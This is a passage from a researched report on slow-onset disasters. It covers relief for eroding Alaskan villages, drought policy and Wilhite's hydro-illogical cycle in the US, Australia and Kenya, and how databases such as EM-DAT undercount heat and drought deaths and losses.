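A single refusal shows that a village can be close to destruction by erosion and still not get a disaster declaration, but it doesn't show that the slow onset was the reason. Newtok and Kipnuk applied eight years apart, under different presidents, and FEMA changed its rules for tribes in between. Newtok wanted tens of millions of dollars for a new town, while Kipnuk wanted repairs. Reporters and auditors also choose the most endangered villages, so it is easy to miss villages that got help without publicity or never asked for it.

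A sudden disaster is neither necessary nor sufficient for a village to get relocation money. Newtok received $25 million each from Congress and the Interior Department without a disaster declaration for its erosion, while Kipnuk has had two declarations and still lacks the money to move.

Statewide reviews give a better idea of how many villages face the same problem, although their totals depend on how much danger counts.

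| Review | Villages | What reviewers counted |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2003 | 184 of 213 | Flooding or erosion to some extent |
| GAO, 2009 | 31 | Imminent threat from flooding or erosion |
| GAO, 2022 | 73 of 187 | High threat from erosion, flooding or thaw |
| Health consortium, 2024 | 144 | Threat from erosion, flooding, thaw or a combination |

The rise from 31 endangered villages in 2009 to 73 in 2022 does not show that the number more than doubled, because the two counts used different methods. In 2009 GAO took a list from the Army Corps of Engineers and added villages that were exploring a move, without assessing the dangers itself. The 2022 figure came from the Denali Commission's 2019 scores, which also covered permafrost thaw and placed villages in three groups for each threat. GAO reviewed the commission's method and considered it sound enough for comparing villages. GAO also sought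 interviews with 12 villages that it had earlier identified as imminently threatened, but only four agreed, so it warned against generalising from them.

GAO's spending figures are the strongest evidence that the shortage extends beyond the villages in the news. Ten agencies committed about $391 million to repairs and protection in Alaska's Native villages from 2016 to 2020, yet more than a third of the highly threatened villages received nothing. These totals don't show whether villages with a recent declared storm did better than the others, so they can't test the pattern seen in Kipnuk.

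Using a 2020 estimate, the health consortium put the cost of protecting infrastructure in Native communities at $4.3 billion over 50 years. The $78 million a year that federal agencies were already committing falls further short of the need than the estimate's average of $86 million a year suggests, because some of the federal money went on repairs and villages like Nunapitchuk can't wait for the later decades. Spread over 144 communities, $4.3 billion is about $30 million each. Moving the 73 highly threatened villages at Newtok's price would cost nearly $12 billion, so the estimate can only be adequate if most villages stay where they are.

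## Drought policy histories and the hydro-illogical cycle

Storms gave Alaska's eroding villages access to funds that erosion alone had not. Drought has no sudden event like a storm to prompt action, so governments tend to act once the losses are severe and lose interest when it rains. Donald Wilhite, the founding director of the US National Drought Mitigation Center, calls this pattern the hydro-illogical cycle, a pun on the hydrological cycle of evaporation and rain. He has long argued that governments should prepare between droughts. Many governments have adopted drought plans, but fewer have paid for the measures in them, and nobody has shown convincingly how much money planning saves.

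### The stages of the cycle

*Drought Preparedness Planning* (Wilhite, Hayes and Knutson, 2005) shows the cycle as a loop of six stages: rain, apathy, drought, awareness, concern and panic. In a hypothetical farming district with one reservoir, people are apathetic while rain keeps the reservoir full because they have little reason to think about a shortage, and the council puts off mending leaky pipes or drilling a spare well. The drought starts unnoticed because the first dry weeks are pleasant. People become aware of it when the pastures turn brown. As the reservoir drops, they become concerned and the council asks them to use less water. Panic sets in when wells fail and farmers begin selling their herds. By then, little can be done except to truck in water and hand out money. When the rain returns, the council drops the subject, often long before the reservoir is full.

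The US drought of 1988 followed the hydro-illogical cycle, except that the public lost interest years before the drought ended. Wilhite (1993), in *Understanding the Phenomenon of Drought*, traced the shortage to the summer of 1985, so water deficits had been building for nearly three years before most people noticed. In 1988 severe or extreme drought covered nearly 40% of the country. Public awareness rose sharply that spring and early summer and faded by late autumn, although the drought continued in parts of the West until early 1993. Estimated losses in 1988 were nearly $40 billion, including nearly $5 billion in federal relief, mainly for farming.

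### Why drought produces the cycle

The cycle combines two failures, late alarm and later neglect, and slow onset explains the late alarm well. Wilhite and Glantz (1985), in *Understanding the Drought Phenomenon*, quote the meteorologist Tannehill's remark that "we scarcely know a drought when we see one". Tannehill argued that the first rainless day contributes as much to a drought as the last, but nobody knows how serious the drought will be until the rains return. An official who restricts water after 30 dry days causes definite hardship for a benefit that depends on the next 60 days, and the restriction will look unnecessary if it rains on day 31.

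Experts can also disagree about whether there is a drought, so officials who want to delay a response can usually find a definition that supports waiting. Wilhite and Glantz reviewed more than 150 published definitions of drought. One counted six days without rain as a drought in Bali, while another, for Libya, required annual rainfall below 180 mm. Some scientists and policymakers said a drought in north-eastern Brazil had lasted five years, but meteorologists found that only two of those years had been dry enough to count.

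Slow onset is a weaker explanation for the neglect, since people also forget floods and earthquakes. Differences in recovery may matter more. After an earthquake, a city has to rebuild and can choose stronger buildings. Wilhite (2017), in *Drought management and policy*, points out that recovery from drought requires no reconstruction, so governments have no similar moment when they must decide what to do differently. Voters' apparent preference for relief over preparedness may also contribute.

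Drought relief can make the next drought more damaging. Suppose one rancher spends $20,000 on storing hay while a neighbour stores none. When the rains fail, the neighbour runs out of feed first and qualifies for aid, while the first rancher's losses may be too small to qualify. Wilhite argues that this rewards poor management and makes people depend on relief. That is plausible, but some ranchers have no hay because they couldn't afford any, and withholding relief would hurt them most. Wilhite accepts that governments must provide some emergency aid in severe droughts, but thinks it should not encourage people to overuse land and water.

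### Planning by stages

Wilhite's alternative has three parts. The first is continuous monitoring of rain, snow, rivers, groundwater, reservoirs and soil, in wet years as well as dry ones, with regular reports to decision-makers. The second is an assessment of who is vulnerable and why, based largely on who suffered in earlier droughts. The third is a set of measures agreed in advance, some to be taken before any drought and others when conditions reach a stated level.

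States can use records of past damage to set the precipitation levels at which they respond to drought. Wilhite and Glantz describe a study of Illinois by the climatologist Changnon, who compared 12-month precipitation totals with the harm that followed. At 75% of normal, the shortage affected only some farming and the water supply of a few small towns. At 60% it affected all farming, and at 50% it also affected most urban and industrial users. Based on these figures, a state could check small towns' wells at 75%, arrange feed for livestock at 60%, and ration city water before the total reaches 50%.

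Colorado had a plan of this kind by the early 1980s. In 1981 it developed an index that combines reservoir levels, streamflow and mountain precipitation, because the state's high river basins depend on melting snow. Values usually run from +4 (extremely wet) to −4 (extreme drought), and anything between +1 and −1 is roughly normal. At −1, a task force begins to assess the snowpack and soil moisture. The first step therefore comes at the edge of normal conditions, where a false alarm wastes little more than some officials' time, and more expensive steps can wait for worse readings.

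A plan can also state when a drought is over. The National Drought Policy Commission's *Preparing for Drought in the 21st Century* (2000) notes that some regions set exit points as well as triggers, such as a specific reservoir level on a given date. An exit point keeps restrictions in force after the first heavy rain, when political interest tends to disappear.

Kenya's National Drought Management Authority, founded in 2011, publishes monthly bulletins that place each of 23 arid and semi-arid counties in one of five phases: normal, alert, alarm, emergency or recovery. The phases follow the order in which a drought does its damage. A county enters the alert phase when rainfall and vegetation fall outside their usual range for the season, the alarm phase when livestock and access to water also deteriorate, and the emergency phase when indicators of people's welfare, such as child malnutrition,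 worsen too. County plans match actions to phases. For example, officials might vaccinate animals and repair boreholes during an alert, and buy weak animals from herders during an alarm, while the animals are still worth something. There is a recovery phase because herders who have lost most of their animals still need help after it rains.

Kenya still needed a political decision and money after it began classifying drought by phase. Parliament provided for a national drought emergency fund in 2016, but the regulations for running it came only in 2021. That September the president declared the drought a national disaster, although the drought authority had been classifying counties by phase for years.

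### The United States: better monitoring, no national policy

The National Drought Policy Commission collected earlier estimates of what the federal government had spent on major droughts and converted them to 1998 dollars.

| Drought | Federal response, in 1998 dollars |
|---|---|
| 1953–1956 | $3.3 billion |
| 1976–1977 | At least $6.5 billion |
| 1988–1989 | About $6 billion, without crop insurance payments |

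The National Drought Policy Commission concluded that extraordinary drought spending from 1952 to 1988 averaged at least half a billion dollars a year. The three sums add up to $15.8 billion, or about $430 million a year, so the Commission either rounded up or allowed for costs outside the table. In the late 1990s, federal funding for drought, floods and economic assistance approached $16 billion over two years, but the Commission did not say how much of it was for drought.

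Federal drought aid often came late. At the Commission's hearing in Austin, Texas, a farmer described a severe drought in the summer of 1999. The harvest ended in August, but the local federal office couldn't take an application for aid until December, and aid was still unavailable in February 2000. Congress usually had to appropriate the money after the damage, and officials then had to process tens or hundreds of thousands of applications.

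Congress created the National Drought Policy Commission in 1998 to recommend a national policy based on preparedness. Its members, who included a rancher, a mayor, a governor and several federal officials, found 88 federal drought-related programmes that had received money in the previous ten years. They counted 47 that helped with response, 42 with mitigation, 22 with monitoring or research, and only seven with planning, with some programmes counted in more than one category. The count doesn't include budgets, so it can't show how much more the government spent on response than on preparation.

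The Commission proposed that federal policy should favour "preparedness over insurance, insurance over relief, and incentives over regulation". It asked Congress to pass a National Drought Preparedness Act and to set up a council to oversee the policy. By March 2009 Congress had considered some of the recommendations but had passed no comprehensive drought law, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009). The Service attributed this to drought's changing nature, divided responsibilities, and the number of federal programmes and congressional committees involved. There was still no comprehensive policy during the 2012 drought, and the administration responded that August with measures such as waiving some trucking rules and buying more meat (Congressional Research Service, 2012).

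Monitoring did improve. The US Drought Monitor, the map the Department of Agriculture uses for fast-track designations, started in 1999, and in 2006 Congress passed a law to set up a national drought information system. Monitoring was probably easier to agree on than the rest of the Commission's programme because it costs fairly little and doesn't require anyone to give up relief.

Wilhite (2011), in *Improving Drought Preparedness in the United States*, judged that the country had made "considerable progress" over 25 years, mainly because many more states had drought plans, but that it had not adopted a national policy. A few years later, in *Drought Risk Reduction*, Wilhite counted plans in 47 of the 50 states, only 12 of which put more emphasis on mitigation. Historically, most of the plans had dealt with how to respond once a drought had arrived. A state can therefore have a plan and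 still go through the whole cycle, perhaps with a better-organised response.

### Australia: self-reliance with an exception

Australia went further than the United States by changing who was supposed to bear the cost of drought. In 1989 the federal government removed drought from its natural disaster relief scheme after a leaked state government report suggested considerable misuse of drought payments in Queensland. According to the Australian government's *Drought plan review report*, a review had found the old relief badly targeted, and the relief also distorted the prices of farm supplies and discouraged farmers from preparing.

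Under the National Drought Policy of 1992, federal and state governments treated drought as a normal risk of farming, which farmers should manage themselves with help from research, training and tax-favoured savings. The governments made an exception by offering extra support in droughts so severe that even a good manager could not be expected to cope, but a region had to show "exceptional circumstances" to get it.

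The exception required a trigger, which brought back the problem that governments had hoped to avoid. Under the criteria that ministers settled on later in the 1990s, an event had to occur no more than once every 20 to 25 years on average, cause a severe fall in farm income for more than about a year, and be a discrete event, separate from long-term economic change. These criteria suit drought badly. A district with a century of rainfall records would have had only four or five such droughts, too few to say with much confidence how rare the latest one is. And if dry years become more common as the climate changes, a ruinous drought may not be rare enough to qualify.

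Officials also had to draw boundaries around each affected area. Farmers outside these boundaries, which the *Drought plan review report* calls "lines on maps", could not get help even if they were in the same drought as their neighbours inside. In 2009 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, found the arrangements inequitable. The last declarations lapsed on 30 April 2012, and the federal government no longer declares droughts. State and territory governments now run their own drought programmes.

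The federal government kept spending on drought after declarations ended. When drought returned to eastern Australia later in the decade, the government gave grants to local councils and income support to farm families. In 2019, Parliament set up the Future Drought Fund, an investment fund that pays out A$100 million a year for preparedness. The fund is the clearest case in these histories of a government paying for drought preparation in wet years as well as dry ones.

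Botterill and Hayes, in *Drought triggers and declarations*, describe the US system of drought triggers as the most sophisticated in the world and Australia's national drought policy as the most developed and longest-standing one based on managing risk. Neither was enough to break the hydro-illogical cycle, because American officials had good measurements but no national policy to act on them, and Australia's policy relied on a poor test for its exceptions.

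### International drought talks

In March 2013 more than 400 people from 87 countries met in Geneva for the High-level Meeting on National Drought Policy. Three UN bodies organised it, including the secretariat of the UN Convention to Combat Desertification, a 1994 treaty that also covers drought. *The High-Level Meeting on National Drought Policy* (Sivakumar, Wilhite and colleagues, 2014) lists five goals from the meeting's policy document, covering preparedness, monitoring, insurance, a safety net of relief, and coordination. These closely follow the goals the US Commission set in 2000, including the wish for "customer-oriented" services, so the organisers were recommending a programme that Congress had not enacted. The governments' final declaration encouraged national drought policies and asked richer countries to help poorer ones. The meeting also led to training workshops and an advisory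 programme.

The desertification convention's members then sought a firmer agreement on drought. They adopted a policy framework in 2017 and set up working groups in 2019 and 2022. At their conference in Riyadh in December 2024, they couldn't agree on whether to negotiate a binding protocol or a looser framework.

Delegates again failed to agree on a drought protocol in Ulaanbaatar in August 2026. African countries wanted a protocol, while the United Kingdom and Australia opposed a binding one, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–28 August 2026* (2026). The Cook Islands warned that a protocol could give countries more obligations without more capacity to meet them. Delegates also argued over whether drought is a global challenge or a local phenomenon that occurs in many places, because other countries have less reason to pay for a local problem.

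The United States had been open to a voluntary instrument in Riyadh but now rejected even that. Down To Earth (2026), an Indian environmental magazine, reported that the US delegation considered drought a domestic, bilateral or regional matter. An unnamed negotiator told the magazine that the delegation also feared a larger secretariat and budget. The conference agreed only to continue discussions at its next session, in Egypt, and to make drought a separate agenda item at every regular session after that.

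Yasmine Fouad, who heads the convention's secretariat, told reporters that the missing agreement need not delay funding for countries that already have drought plans. Funding has been slow, however. Donors had pledged more than $12 billion to a drought partnership by the end of the Riyadh conference. Twenty months later, the secretariat reported only that the partnership had "moved closer to operational delivery", and a pooled fund for about 70 countries was still at the proposal stage. The Ulaanbaatar conference also announced $1.3 billion for land restoration and drought resilience, of which $644.5 million was new, according to the World Resources Institute's *STATEMENT* (2026). The secretariat estimates an annual investment shortfall of $278 billion in these two areas, more than 400 times the new money.

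### Does planning cost less?

Claims that planning saves money are much more common than measurements. *Breaking the Hydro-illogical Cycle*, a set of slides about drought policy workshops, labels crisis management "expensive" and risk management an "investment", but gives no figures for either. Wilhite (1997) reports in *Improving Drought Management in the West* that James Lee Witt, then the head of FEMA, had concluded that each dollar spent on mitigation would save two dollars in future disaster costs. Wilhite thought this was probably a very conservative estimate.

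Witt's two-to-one figure is weak evidence about the return on preparing for drought. He was talking about disasters in general, and FEMA's repair costs come largely from damage to buildings and infrastructure, which drought seldom causes. The return from raising houses above flood level is a poor guide to the return from a better early warning system or a backup well.

Comparing droughts over time doesn't settle the question either. If the federal government had spent less in 1988–1989 than in 1976–1977, the cause could have been better planning, but it could also have been a milder drought, different crops or a less generous Congress. The costs in the Commission's table are also incomplete in different ways.

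Comparing places is also difficult. Because 47 of the 50 US states have plans, only three are left for comparison. Researchers could compare the 12 states that emphasise mitigation with the others, but those 12 chose that emphasis themselves. They may have had worse droughts, which would make planning look expensive, or richer and better-run governments, which would make it look effective. Comparisons between countries have the same problem, because governments able to run a system like Kenya's or Australia's differ in many ways from governments that have none.

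If federal drought relief costs $430 million a year in 1998 dollars, a programme that cut it by a tenth would save the Treasury about $43 million a year. The programme would pay for itself from the budget only if it cost less than that. But total losses in 1988 were about eight times federal relief. At that ratio, a programme that cut all losses by a tenth might save the country about $340 million for every $43 million it saved the Treasury. If it cost $100 million a year, it would be a good investment for the country but a loss for the federal budget. Most of the savings would go to farmers, towns and businesses, which may help explain why governments adopt drought plans more readily than they fund them.

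## Disaster databases checked against other measurements

Showing what drought planning saves requires good figures for the losses droughts cause. Researchers often start with EM-DAT, the Emergency Events Database, which the Centre for Research on the Epidemiology of Disasters (CRED) at the University of Louvain in Belgium has run since 1988. It lists more than 27,000 disasters since 1900 and is free for non-commercial use. It works best for large, sudden disasters since 2000. CRED's staff acknowledge that it misses most drought deaths and many heat deaths, and other measurements suggest that the gaps are large.

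### How a disaster enters EM-DAT

According to EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria*, CRED includes a disaster in the database if at least ten people are dead or missing, if at least 100 people are affected, or if it leads to an emergency declaration or a call for international help. For older disasters without figures, staff can also accept a description such as the worst disaster in a country. Economic loss is not a criterion, so a drought that destroys a billion dollars' worth of wheat is included only if it meets one of the others.

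CRED's staff compile the database from documents that other organisations publish. *EM-DAT*, a 2025 paper by Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues on the team that runs the database, lists the 20 sources behind 97% of the entries for 2000–2023. The news agency Agence France-Presse contributed to the most entries, 9,366, three times as many as the insurance broker Aon, which comes next. Aid organisations supply many of the figures for people affected, and reinsurers are an important source of figures for economic damage. The 20 include two specialist flood services, an earthquake service and, for epidemics, the World Health Organization. None specialises in drought or heat, although the World Food Programme, which responds to hunger, contributed to 166 entries.

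EM-DAT keeps an entry private until two sources confirm that it meets a criterion for inclusion, according to its *Protocols*. Staff check new entries every month and review the whole year's entries the following January and February. The two-source rule works well for floods, because reporters publish a death toll within days and an aid agency soon publishes its own. A drought may have no published death toll to confirm.

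EM-DAT includes some slow-onset disasters, although CRED defines a disaster partly as "an unforeseen and often sudden event". EM-DAT's *Data Structure and Content Description* lists 796 droughts and 344 heatwaves, compared with about 6,000 floods. Staff must enter a start year, but they can leave the month and day blank for a disaster that develops gradually. A drought without an exact start date is therefore easier to record in EM-DAT than to have declared a disaster in the US. EM-DAT has no category for sea-level rise, salinization or gradual erosion.

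### Declarations as a way into the record

A government declaration can qualify a disaster for EM-DAT, so the rules for declarations also affect the historical record. Hazards that rarely receive declarations, such as extreme heat in the United States, seldom enter the database this way.

An emergency declaration affects whether EM-DAT lists a heatwave mainly when nobody has counted the deaths or the people affected. The Chicago heatwave of 1995 killed hundreds of people, so it passes the ten-death test without a declaration. But suppose two neighbouring countries each have five deadly heatwaves and neither registers deaths reliably. If one government declares an emergency in two of them and the other never does, EM-DAT could list two heatwaves for the first country and none for the second, which would then look safer.

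The European Commission's risk data platform uses EM-DAT in an index that compares countries' disaster risk, and Delforge and colleagues warn that incomplete data can distort how governments and donors allocate aid. A country with few recorded heatwaves would then have a weaker case for funding to prepare for heat, and might be less able to count deaths in later heatwaves.

It is unclear how often this happens. EM-DAT's public table shows whether each disaster had an emergency declaration or an appeal for help, so a researcher could look for entries that qualified only on those grounds. Heatwaves missing from the database are much harder to count.

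Declarations also make the criteria less consistent over time. RADIX's *EM-DAT and quantitative analysis*, a critique on a disaster research website, points out that declaring an emergency is mainly a political decision. A leader may refuse to ask for help for fear of looking incompetent, or ask for it to look decisive. Countries' legal powers to declare emergencies have also changed greatly since 1900.

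### How gradual harm goes missing

Even when a slow disaster is in the database, its dates may be missing or wrong. *SHEDIS-Temperature* (Lindersson and Messori, 2025) matched 382 records of heatwaves and cold waves from 1979–2018 with weather data. Only about half of the records had start and end days. In about a quarter of those, the two days were the same, although CRED describes both hazards as typically lasting at least two days. The researchers therefore used only the months and added a week at each end. For many records this produced a window of about six weeks, which is a poor basis for estimating the temperature when people died.

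Disaster databases miss heat deaths because death certificates seldom list heat as the main cause, and they miss drought deaths because drought kills through hunger and disease. EM-DAT's *Specific Biases* states that the database fails to capture drought deaths because they are overlooked as indirect effects. EM-DAT's report on 2025, *Earth, Wind & Fire* (2026), mentions an estimate of 71,100 excess deaths in Somalia's drought but warns that drought deaths are not usually reported. Spread evenly over 30 months, that estimate comes to about 28,000 deaths a year, about half the yearly average of 57,429 deaths that EM-DAT recorded worldwide from 2005 to 2024 for all natural hazards except biological ones such as epidemics.

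In the 2000s CRED began classifying disasters by the hazard that triggered them and moved most famines under drought. A separate group held 14 major famines that drought had not mainly caused, and CRED removed that group from the main table in September 2023. Users can still download an older copy that includes them.

The thresholds can also exclude disasters that kill a large share of a small community. RADIX gives the example of a village of 90 people in which lightning kills nine. If the village copes with help from nearby, the disaster meets none of the criteria. For gradual harm, the lack of an event is probably a bigger obstacle than the ten-death threshold. EM-DAT records disasters by country, so scattered deaths can qualify if someone adds them up. If malnutrition killed two children a year in each of 1,000 villages, the country would lose 2,000 children annually, but CRED would have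 nothing to enter unless an agency reported those deaths as a single disaster.

Hazards that occur together are also hard to record, because each entry has one main type. CRED added a field for associated hazards, so staff can record a wildfire alongside a drought, but the deaths appear as one total. EM-DAT's *General Issues* describes a hypothetical heatwave that crosses a border. One country's institutions might count deaths from wildfires and air pollution while the other's do not, and the two might classify the disaster differently. CRED would publish both figures because it has no model for correcting such differences.

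### One French heatwave, counted three ways

A record-breaking heatwave reached mainland France on 17 June 2026. To estimate the excess mortality, the public health agency based the expected number of deaths on a statistical model of previous years, according to Associated Press' *France recorded 5,700 more deaths than usual during its historic June heatwave* (2026). The calculation covers 92 departments, on the days when each was in the heatwave, up to 2 July. Santé publique France's *Heat Waves and Health* (2026) gives the figures:

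- Deaths from all causes: 21,674
- Expected deaths: 15,910
- Excess deaths: 21,674 − 15,910 = 5,764, or 36.2% above the expected number

The deadliest disaster EM-DAT listed for 2025, an earthquake in Myanmar, killed at least 3,820 people. By the agency's figures, heat in one rich country killed about 50% more people in a little over two weeks.

The 5,764 was not the only figure in circulation. Keating (2026), in *Q&A*, collected earlier estimates for the website Carbon Brief.

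| Estimate | Period | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's early count of excess deaths | 22–28 June | 2,025 |
| Climate scientists' model of heat-related deaths | 17 days in June | More than 2,700 |
| Agency's later count of excess deaths | 17 June–2 July | 5,764 |

The early figure is low partly because it covers one week and relied on electronic death certificates that were still incomplete. Santé publique France's *Update on all-cause mortality for the period from June 22 to 28* (2026) reports a rise of nearly 30% over the previous week, but the heatwave had already begun that previous week, so the comparison understates its effect.

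The final count is about twice the modelled figure, which is harder to explain because the periods are similar. Modellers estimate heat deaths by applying the past relationship between temperature and deaths to the new temperatures. If this heat was worse than anything in the past data, the model may have underestimated its effects. The agency's count includes every extra death in the period, whatever the cause. Neither method identifies which individuals died of heat.

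CRED's informal rules favour later figures and those covering a wider area and a longer period, so its staff would probably choose 5,764 deaths. If they had only the early figure, EM-DAT would show about a third as many for the same heatwave.

Estimates of excess mortality are also less reliable when the effect is small. If the expected number of deaths in France were 3% too low, the true figure would be 16,387 and the excess would fall by 477, or 8%, to 5,287. But if the heatwave had raised deaths by only 5%, the estimated excess would have been about 800, and the same error would have reduced it by 60%. This is one reason a mild heatwave, or a drought that raises death rates slightly for years, is difficult to measure.

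### Heat deaths in Europe and sub-Saharan Africa

The difference between recorded and estimated deaths is larger for Europe as a whole. As of 17 March 2026, EM-DAT listed 16,607 deaths worldwide for 2025, of which 0.2%, or about 33, were in Europe. In a footnote, CRED cited a provisional figure of 16,469 "preventable" heat-related deaths in European cities that summer, almost as many as its worldwide total.

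CRED attributes this gap to reporting delays and says the missing deaths may appear later, so much of it could close. Until then, anyone using the database to compare continents would conclude that natural hazards killed hardly anyone in Europe in 2025.

The summer of 2026 was worse. Barnes, Masselot and colleagues (2026), in *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe*, estimated 50,391 heat-related deaths in 854 cities from June to August, with a 95% interval of 46,026 to 53,878. They applied each city's past relationship between temperature and deaths in each age group to the temperatures of 2026. That is roughly 290 deaths per million among the cities' approximately 173 million residents.

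Their interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Barnes and colleagues say their estimate of deaths depends somewhat on their assumptions about the population's size and age. A model based on past summers also can't easily show whether people coped better this time. If a city had halved its heat deaths in 2026 by opening hundreds of cooling centres, the model would still predict the toll expected without them.

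Researchers often can't make the same comparison for sub-Saharan Africa because they lack the death records needed to estimate excess mortality. *Knowing What We Know* (Clarke, Blanchard et al., 2018) reports that two-thirds of the world's 56 million annual deaths go unregistered. A heatwave in the region can therefore be missing from both EM-DAT and the mortality estimates that would reveal the omission.

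CRED's staff say that heatwaves are often overlooked in the region, and that seven countries (Japan, India, Pakistan, the United States, Belgium, France and the United Kingdom) account for 32% of the 275 heatwaves recorded from 2000 to 2024. That figure is weaker evidence of uneven recording than it looks, because those countries have more than a quarter of the world's people. Europe's many small countries also inflate its numbers, since each country gets its own record. The European heatwave of 2003 produced 15 records in Lindersson and Messori's sample, while a heatwave of the same size within India would produce one.

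Weather data could in principle reveal the heatwaves missing from EM-DAT, because satellites and weather models cover countries that have no death register. Lindersson and Messori's dataset can't reveal them, because they started from EM-DAT's records and then looked up the weather. Searching for extreme heat in populated places that has no EM-DAT record would show where to look for deaths, though not how many there were.

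### Drought losses on farms

Records of economic losses are even less complete than records of deaths. Delforge and colleagues found that only about 20% of EM-DAT's entries have a figure for total damage. Our World in Data's *Is the number of natural disasters increasing?* reports that 13% of disasters in Africa from 2000 to 2019 had any economic loss on record. Insured losses are easier to find, so the records are more likely to include wrecked buildings in rich countries than dead cattle in poor ones.

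*Impact monitoring tools and gaps*, a 2025 assessment by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), draws instead on 96 surveys from 63 countries between 2007 and 2024. Governments and international agencies carry out these surveys after some large disasters to estimate the damage and losses in each part of the economy. Agriculture bore 23% of the losses on average. Floods did the most total damage to farming, but agriculture's share of losses was highest in droughts, at nearly 80%.

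If four-fifths of drought losses fall on farms, a database that relies on reinsurers for data on economic damage will probably miss much of the cost wherever few farmers have insurance. FAO says drought is typically underreported in EM-DAT and expects that recorded farm losses would be substantially higher if governments did more surveys after droughts.

The surveys don't show how much EM-DAT misses, because FAO did not compare their figures with EM-DAT's for the same droughts. FAO warns that the sample isn't representative. Governments usually commission these surveys in low-income countries after the most damaging disasters, and have done far fewer after droughts than after floods or storms. The surveys therefore share one of EM-DAT's weaknesses, since someone has to decide that a disaster has happened before anyone measures it. They also concentrate on the period just after a disaster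 and can miss later losses, such as those a herder suffers during the years it takes to rebuild a breeding herd.

### What governments report to the UN

Governments voluntarily report disaster losses each year to the Sendai Framework's own recording system, the Sendai Framework Monitor. One of the framework's targets is a lower average death rate from disasters in 2020–2030 than in 2005–2015. According to PreventionWeb's *Sendai Framework Indicators*, the indicators have the same scope as the framework, so they cover slow-onset disasters.

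The definition of a death is narrower. A government counts people who died during or directly after a disaster, as a direct result of the hazardous event. A drowning in the Guadalupe flood clearly qualifies, but a child's death from measles in Baidoa after months of hunger probably doesn't, because the drought's effect was indirect. A government could follow the definition carefully and report no deaths from a drought that killed tens of thousands of people.

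In February 2017, 44 officials and researchers met in London to improve the draft guidance. Clarke and colleagues report that the participants found some deaths hard to attribute to a disaster. In a drought, people may die because clinics stop working or infections spread. After any disaster, someone with a chronic illness may die months or years later because treatment was interrupted. The participants wanted the guidance to identify the common causes of death for each type of hazard. Clarke and colleagues also suggested using the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates deaths with statistical models.

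Better counting could also make a government's record look worse. For example, a country might have reported 100 flood deaths a year in 2005–2015 and no heat deaths, because nobody estimated them. If by 2028 it had cut flood deaths to 60 a year and started to report 2,000 heat deaths a year, its reported death rate would be about 20 times higher, even though fewer people died in floods.

FAO found that 87 countries had reported direct agricultural losses at least once since 2015, but the number reporting had fallen considerably in recent years. Only 10% of countries said which type of hazard had caused the losses, so the reports can't show how much of the total loss was due to drought.

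In June 2025 UNDRR launched DELTA Resilience to replace DesInventar, a system in which countries keep detailed local records of losses. DELTA Resilience is a joint project with the UN Development Programme and the World Meteorological Organization. It links loss records to weather services' records of hazardous events and can trace effects from one part of the economy to another. Each country runs its own copy.

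This could help with heatwaves and droughts. If a weather service has already logged a heatwave, health officials can link deaths to it later, even if no one declared an emergency. But DELTA Resilience doesn't by itself change the definition of a disaster death or register deaths that now go unrecorded. It also seems less suited to a coast that erodes a little every year, because there may be no hazardous event for a government to link the loss to.

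### The case for a fixed threshold

CRED has good reasons for keeping its simple criteria. Ten deaths meant the same in 2000 as in 2025, and requiring two sources keeps out rumours. If staff added modelled deaths whenever a research group published some, a country's disaster toll would depend on how much research had been done there. Modelled estimates also vary widely with the method, as in the French figures and the two tolls for California's 2022 heatwave, one of which is about twice the other.

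These arguments are strong for earthquakes and floods but much weaker for heat, because EM-DAT already includes excess-mortality estimates wherever its sources supply them. The database therefore mixes counted and modelled deaths, and does so unevenly between countries. Ten deaths is also an odd threshold for a heatwave, because ten extra deaths would be 0.06% of the 15,910 deaths expected in France in that period, far too few to detect statistically. In practice, a heatwave enters the record if someone studies it and finds a large effect.

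A better approach might be to keep the existing column of reported deaths and add a separate one for excess deaths, with the method and the interval. Users could then compare figures of the same kind. This would take extra work, and CRED lost its main US grant at the beginning of 2025, after about 25 years of support, according to EM-DAT's *Introduction*. The database is still running, but staff may find it hard to keep up their periodic searches of the scientific literature for missing deaths.

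### Which trends hold up

UN bodies' claims that the number of disasters rose four- or fivefold in 50 years are unreliable because the recording of disasters improved over that period. The World Meteorological Organization, for example, counted 711 disasters in 1970–1979 and 3,536 in 2000–2009. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance began compiling disaster data in 1973, and CRED took over the database in 1988 and created EM-DAT. Satellites and the internet also made it easier to learn about distant disasters. Most of the added entries were small disasters, which earlier compilers would have been most likely to miss. CRED strongly recommends excluding data from before 2000 when looking for trends.

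Our World in Data finds no clear increase in the total number of recorded disasters since 2000. There were 358 in 2025, compared with an average of 377 a year from 2005 to 2024. This is reasonable evidence that the total hasn't risen sharply, but it doesn't rule out increases in particular hazards or places, and the counts don't measure severity.

Starting the analysis in 2000 doesn't solve the reporting problem for heat or drought. About four-fifths of the heatwaves in EM-DAT date from 2000 or later, and the database can't show how much of that is due to more heat and how much to more reporting. Researchers sometimes remove disasters with few deaths, which makes the trend more robust for floods and storms. But a drought whose deaths nobody counted is recorded with zero deaths, so this filter would also remove many droughts.

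EM-DAT's death total for 2025 was less than a third of the 20-year average. CRED attributes this partly to the absence of a huge disaster, such as the 2010 Haiti earthquake, and partly to heat deaths that hadn't yet been reported. The database isn't good evidence that drought deaths are falling, because it has never recorded them properly.

The most useful evidence on heat trends comes from applying one method to several years. *European summer 'deadliest' for heatwaves* (Beament, 2026) reports a modelled toll of 50,391 deaths for 2026, compared with about 28,000 in 2003 and 29,000 in 2022. Three exceptional summers are too few to establish a trend, and an ageing population could account for part of the rise. But the increase since 2022 is too large for a few years of ageing to explain much of it, and better reporting can't explain it because the model estimates deaths from temperatures,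 not from disaster reports.

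## Studies of news coverage, voters and relief

Researchers have shown fairly convincingly that news coverage makes the US government more likely to send relief after a foreign disaster, at least for disasters that only just make the evening news. The evidence that droughts get less relief because they make poor news is much weaker. Politicians' incentives may also explain the neglect of slow disasters. Voters reward relief but not preparedness, and governments may avoid asking for drought aid because a request suggests that they failed to prepare.

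### Big news as a natural experiment

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day a student shot and wounded six classmates near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine massacre. US television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims received no US government relief. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, the networks had covered an Indian storm of similar size. Two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which released relief.

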